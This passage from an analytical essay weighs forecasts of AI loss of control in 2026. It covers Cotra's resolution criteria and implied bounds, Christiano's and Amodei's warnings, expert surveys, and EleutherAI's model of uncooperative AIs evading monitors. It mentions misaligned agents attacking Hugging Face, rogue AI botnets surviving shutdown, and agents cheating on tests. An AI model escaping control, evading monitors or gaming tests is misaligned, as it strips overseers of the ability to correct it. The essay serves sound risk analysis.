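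The persistent program on hacked computers is harder to judge. Suppose it is running on 100,000 machines and nobody controls it. If only police and technology companies are fighting it, the answer is no, because the armed forces have not joined in. If they do join in, and the number of infected machines falls by 20% a month, about 51,000 will still be infected after three months. The program meets the third rule, even though it would die out in a little over four years if the decline continued. The experts would have to notice the decline and vote no.

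The defended industrial base, which is how Cotra's main route ends, ought to be the easiest case, but the sample criteria handle it badly.

| Case | Verdict under the sample criteria | Verdict under Cotra's definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | No | No |
| Program on hacked computers that the military does not attack | No | Depends on whether it would survive |
| Program on hacked computers that is shrinking under military attack | No | No, if it would die out |
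| Industrial base that survives a military attack | Yes | Yes |
| Industrial base that the government decides not to attack | No | Yes, if an attack would fail |
| Industrial base whose AIs prevent the panel from meeting | Void | Yes |

The criteria are clear because judges have to observe a declaration, a date and a vote, but they can miss the cases that people fear most. If the government openly attacked in half of all true cases, and the panel could still meet in 70% of those, only 35% of true cases would count. A forecaster who agreed with Cotra's 0.5% should then give this question less than 0.2%.

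The organisers could drop the second and third rules and ask the experts what would happen if the military attacked. That would restore most of the missing cases, but the verdict would again depend on opinions about a war that had not happened.

### Whether such a forecast is still useful

A government can act on a forecast that nobody can cleanly resolve. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should be enough for governments to treat loss of control as a security priority.

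Cotra wants a forecasting target to expose real disagreement. In Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that the most reliable way to describe an extreme ability was to state the consequences that made people care about it. Her loss-of-control event does this well, because two people can argue productively about whether an army could destroy a population of AIs even if they could never agree on who should judge whether the event had happened.

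Even a perfect judge of whether the event had happened would not help much in learning who is better at forecasting it, because the event is so rare. The usual objection, that forecasters cannot learn this without clear results, therefore misses a larger difficulty. If the event does not happen in 2026, that result is only about 5% more likely under Cotra's forecast than under a forecast of 5%. If one forecaster says 0.5% a year and another says 0.05%, it would take about 150 years without the event for the second to look even twice as credible as the first.

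The four-month debate showed that exposing a disagreement does not settle it either. People who disagree also need questions about the near future that they would answer differently. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions about AI risk. They asked experts to build simple networks of questions whose answers would help predict the outcome.

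A good candidate is whether any AI population survives for 30 days while a company makes shutting it down a high priority. A forecaster who gave that a 5% chance and Cotra's event a 0.5% chance would have to raise the second figure to about 10% if the AIs survived the company's attempt. This assumes that only AIs able to survive a company's attempt could survive an army's. Investigators could probably answer the question from the company's records, without waiting for a military attempt.

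## What probabilities people give the event

Cotra did not publish a calculation behind her 0.5%, but she also gave probabilities for several milestones on the way to unrecoverable loss of control. These limit the probability she could consistently give the event if a milestone happened.

### What the 0.5% implies

She gave full automation of AI research a 10% chance by the end of 2026. Even if every case of the event followed full automation, the chance of the event given automation would be only

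0.5% / 10% = 5%

Cotra wrote that the automation route dominates the 0.5%, so other routes may account for some of it. If they made up a fifth of the total, the figure would be 4%. The same division works for her other milestones.

| Milestone by the end of 2026 | Cotra's probability | Highest possible chance of the event by then, if the milestone happens |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | 10% | 5% |
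| AI better than every human expert | 5% | 10% |
| Self-sufficient AI | 2.5% | 20% |

The last column contains upper bounds, not Cotra's forecasts. The 20% for self-sufficient AI, for example, would fall to 10% if half of the 0.5% came from AIs that still needed people.

The bounds are also imprecise, because small probabilities are hard to estimate. If Cotra's 0.5% could as easily have been 0.3% or 0.7%, and her 10% could have been 7% or 15%, the 5% could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

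The 5% covers both early and late automation, which would leave very different amounts of time for the event. AIs that took over research in May would have seven months to become superhuman and put themselves beyond the reach of an army, while AIs that took over research in December would have a few weeks. Suppose Cotra thought there was a 3% chance of automation by the end of July and a 7% chance later in the year, and that later automation would leave no time for the event. The chance of the event given early automation would then be at most 0.5% / 3%, or about 17%.

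For the same reason, the 5% is not the chance that automating AI research eventually leads to loss of control. If AIs took over research in November 2026 and escaped for good the following March, the loss of control would fall outside the year Cotra's forecast covers.

By early December, most of the 0.5% probability no longer applied. The main route required automation in the middle of the year, which did not happen at Anthropic, and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. If the main route made up 90% of the forecast, ruling it out would leave about 0.05%, which would still be an estimate for a whole year.

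### How her other 2026 forecasts have done

In August, Cotra checked her ten task predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The table combines some of her verdicts with later figures.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | What she expected in January | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 174 in November |
| Longest software task that AI completes half the time | 24 hours | Too long for METR to measure |
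| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | Anthropic alone reached a rate of $68 billion in the third quarter |
| Solve the hardest problem at the mathematical olympiad | 80% likely | Done in July |
| Play a video game as well as a ten-year-old | 80% likely | Done by June |
| Write a publishable paper in a top mathematics journal | 20% likely | AI can do the mathematics, but its writing is in doubt |
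| Match a top player at the game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% likely | Not done by August |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% likely | Not done by August |

The best model scored 154 on Epoch AI's index when Cotra made her forecast, and she expected a gain of 15 points over the year. Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a gain of 20 points in ten months.

Her revenue forecast will probably be too low for a second year. According to Fortune, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second. Another quarter of growth at that rate would bring its revenue to an annual rate of about $100 billion, and OpenAI and xAI would then need only $10 billion between them for the total to reach her median. Her range was wide, however, with a 20% chance that the total would be above $300 billion.

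AI's progress in mathematics surprised her most. In August she called the outcome of her prediction about a publishable paper ambiguous. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. She thought AI had beaten the prediction in spirit. In November, Lee's newsletter Understanding AI reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He guided the approach, so this was not quite the unaided work she had described, but it leaves little doubt about AI's mathematical ability.

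Her ten task predictions look well calibrated so far. Of the five tasks she thought 80% likely, AI had clearly done two by August and probably a third, making a simple visual novel. It seemed on track to make a four-minute video, and she could not tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the five she thought 20% likely, AI had arguably done only the mathematics task, which is consistent with her forecast. She still judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

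She has also overestimated AI. In Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had expected more progress in 2025 than occurred on nearly every benchmark in her survey. The main exception was FrontierMath, another test of mathematics.

### Why she did not raise the 0.5% automatically

In March, Cotra expected AI to complete software tasks of over 100 hours by the end of the year, more than four times her January median. But she still gave full automation of AI research a 10% chance. She thought automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence, however, that she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out its happening soon.

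In August she gave two reasons for not automatically raising her probabilities for the extreme milestones. She had chosen her test tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI is unusually good at such tasks. Other forecasters had also thought her January numbers were a little too high, so faster progress might only have made them about right.

These arguments are reasonable, and the structure of the forecast provides another. Evidence that AI is more capable than expected raises the probability of automated research, and perhaps of AI that could resist an army, but it has little bearing on whether AIs would want to escape control. If Cotra had doubled her probability of automation to 20% and changed nothing else, the 0.5% would have become 1%.

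Her underestimates matter more for 2027, because if AI is more capable at the end of 2026 than she expected, it will start 2027 closer to full automation, with 12 months left to reach it.

### Christiano's higher estimates

Christiano's estimates are much higher. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, from September, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the annual risk rises after the first year, because it would have to average about 6% in the second and third years to bring the total to 15%.

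In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. His event requires more than Cotra's, because AIs that defended a bunker and left everyone else alone would meet her definition but not his. He should therefore think her event at least as likely as his over the same period.

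A week later he said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This wording is consistent with the 4% figure from two months earlier, since 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, so it need not mean that his estimate had risen to 10%.

He had become more worried about the speed of progress, though. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, based on evidence he had little confidence in. That change alone would raise a 4% risk to only about 5%.

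Christiano's other estimates depend on what people do. He gives takeover something like a 50% chance if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, which he hopes they won't. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if the industry doesn't slow down. Only the 10% allows for a slowdown, so dividing it by this one third would not give his probability of takeover given superintelligence.

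Part of the gap between Christiano and Cotra comes from the dates. Her forecast covered 2026 and his covers the year from November 2026, by which time AI had advanced faster than she expected. They may also disagree about what happens after automation. Christiano thinks that within six months of full automation, AI research could make more algorithmic progress than in nearly a decade before it. He expects people to permanently lose control of the resulting superintelligence unless alignment becomes more robust. Cotra's numbers imply at most a 10% chance of the event by the end of 2026 even if AI outperforms every human expert, but her deadline could explain much of why that figure is low.

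He told the Toronto audience that he had no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count, so any probability would be someone's subjective opinion.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (September 2026), discussed the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He worried, without giving a probability, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

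He warns about what such a swarm could do if it were as misaligned as the agents in July. To turn the warning into a forecast, someone would have to estimate the chance that such a swarm appears and makes the attempt. Even a successful attempt might not count as Cotra's event, because people might be able to clean the hijacked computers.

Amodei has estimated the probability of a different outcome, and reports of his estimate vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives it as a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean human extinction.

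### Surveys and forecasting panels

Many more people have given probabilities for disasters that AI might cause. Few of these forecasts are about AI that nobody can stop.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AIs under nobody's control that the US military could not destroy or recapture | End of 2026 | 0.5% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | September 2027 | 4% |
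| Christiano, September | The same | September 2029 | 15% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | A catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people | 2030 | 0.3% |
| The same experts | The same | 2050 | 2% |
| The institute's AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| The same AI forecasters | The same | 2050 | Under 5% |
| Specialists worried about AI | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
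| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Human extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | None | Median 10% |

Averaging the probabilities in the last column would be meaningless because the events differ too much. For example, a rogue AI population that killed nobody would meet Cotra's definition but not the one used by the institute's panel.

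The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict rare events, runs the expert panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions for AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on short-term questions. The experts' 0.3% by 2030 is much lower than Christiano's 15% over three years, but the event they were forecasting counts only if around 800 million people die.

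Probabilities are much higher when the event is defined more broadly. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so the botnet that worries Amodei could qualify because of its cost alone.

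AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the group's fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. About a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

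The survey may not represent the current views of AI researchers. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, so researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found people to invite. The answers also date from well before the events of 2026.

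Wording affects such answers a great deal. In the same survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 as the 50% date for automating every occupation. If a small change in the question can move a date by 56 years, a median of 10% for an event as vague as severe disempowerment cannot be very precise.

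The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all of them specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%.

Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus may not provide a better number. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) complains that these sites and prediction markets cover only a small selection of questions and that their users exploit the resolution criteria. Cotra's event would be especially vulnerable to such exploitation because it involves a hypothetical war.

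AI forecasters avoid some of these problems because people can ask them anything. Alexander says they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he considers it unknown how well they do on less ordinary ones, including conditional questions such as how likely loss of control would be if AI automated its own research. These less ordinary questions matter most here, and the institute's AI forecasters are least proven on them.

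### A model of whether AI stays governable

In *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, models one part of the problem as a contest between two pools of AI labour, both of which help to build the next generation of AI. Cooperative labour produces systems that are easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour produces systems that are harder to oversee and that pass this tendency on.

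Four processes determine which pool grows:

1. Each pool reproduces itself in the next generation of AI.
2. People and cooperative AIs accidentally produce some uncooperative behaviour, which EleutherAI calls leakage.
3. People and cooperative AIs build monitors that find misbehaviour, and then correct what they find.
4. Uncooperative AIs get better at evading the monitors, and AI systems become harder to observe as they grow more complex.

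The central version of the model assumes that the pools reproduce equally well. Leakage therefore puts the cooperative pool at a disadvantage that oversight has to offset.

In this version, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of AI labour, which is a share of the work rather than a probability of losing control. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

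The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The uncooperative share would fall to just under 10% if leakage were half as large as EleutherAI estimates, if uncooperative AIs were about 30% worse than cooperative ones at reproducing themselves, or if finding and fixing misbehaviour were three to six times as effective. If leakage were higher, or if uncooperative AIs had found a very good way to spread, the model would move towards them taking over all AI labour.

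The model also suggests how quickly a failure could develop. The timeline starts when AI labour makes AI development twice as fast as it would be with people working alone. In the typical failure, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years later, when there is ten times as much AI labour. In the fastest failures this takes about five months. METR's central figures imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast by October, slightly short of the starting point.

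EleutherAI acknowledges that the model makes a major simplification by treating all misbehaviour as if it could reproduce itself. An agent that cheats on a test today usually does nothing to make the next model cheat. If most misbehaviour stays like this, the uncooperative pool will remain small. But the model could also underestimate the risk, because it leaves out differences in how well AIs can spread their traits, and those that spread them best could come to dominate.

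The model behind the 25% predicts that newer tests will find misbehaviour in old AI models that earlier tests missed. EleutherAI found signs of this in the reports Anthropic publishes with its AI models. This only weakly supports the 25%, since better tests would find more problems under many other theories too.

The model is most relevant to the part of Cotra's forecast about whether AIs produced by automated research would be misaligned. It does not cover whether they could obtain their own chips or survive an attack, so its results cannot give a probability of her event.

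### Why some people reject the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of claims about superintelligence, think governments should ignore such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they argue that numbers make vague intuitions look like measurements. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They add that governments have to justify costly restrictions to the public, and cannot do so with a forecast that does not come from a validated model or method.

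They object to forecasting only when it is applied to existential risk, where they think useful quantitative models are not feasible. Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

Much of this applies to Cotra's 0.5%. She described a route and defined the event, so people can argue about each step, but nobody has data to check the result. The objection does not show that the risk is low, since the sceptics' 0.12% has no validated model behind it either.

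Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of doom at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Axios. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, also calls any estimate a wild guess, though he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%.

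In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) worries that people often make forecasts to attract attention, and that AI distracts the public from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. He sees more value in forecasting smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, because people can observe whether they happen and may learn something about the larger risks. His suggestion is good for accidents and crime, but it is less useful for Cotra's main route, in which AI could go from harmless to unstoppable within months.

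The 2026 edition of Bengio's report took a position between the forecasters and the sceptics. According to the Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the report found early signs of relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report came out before the summer's break-ins became public.

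### How little one uneventful year teaches

If 2026 ends without the event, that outcome will barely distinguish Cotra's 0.5% forecast from higher ones such as 5%, because a 0.5% forecast implies a 99.5% chance of no event and a 5% forecast implies a 95% chance.

For the evidence to favour the 0.5% forecaster by ten to one, the number of uneventful years would have to be

ln(10) / ln(0.995 / 0.95) ≈ 50

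Against a forecaster who said 10% a year, it would still take 23 years.

The calculation assumes that the years are independent and that each carries the same risk. Neither assumption is realistic for AI. An uneventful 2026 is little evidence about the risk in 2028, when AI may be doing most AI research.

People can learn much faster from forecasts of the earlier steps. Suppose one forecaster had given AI a 20% chance of doing publishable mathematics in 2026 and another had given it 60%. AI's success would favour the second forecaster by three to one after a single year, and two more results like it would raise the ratio to 27 to one.

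But a good record on such questions may not carry over to the extreme ones. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity during the four-month debate that failed to bring their views together. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate, so three years of results had not shown which group's forecasts for the end of the century to trust.
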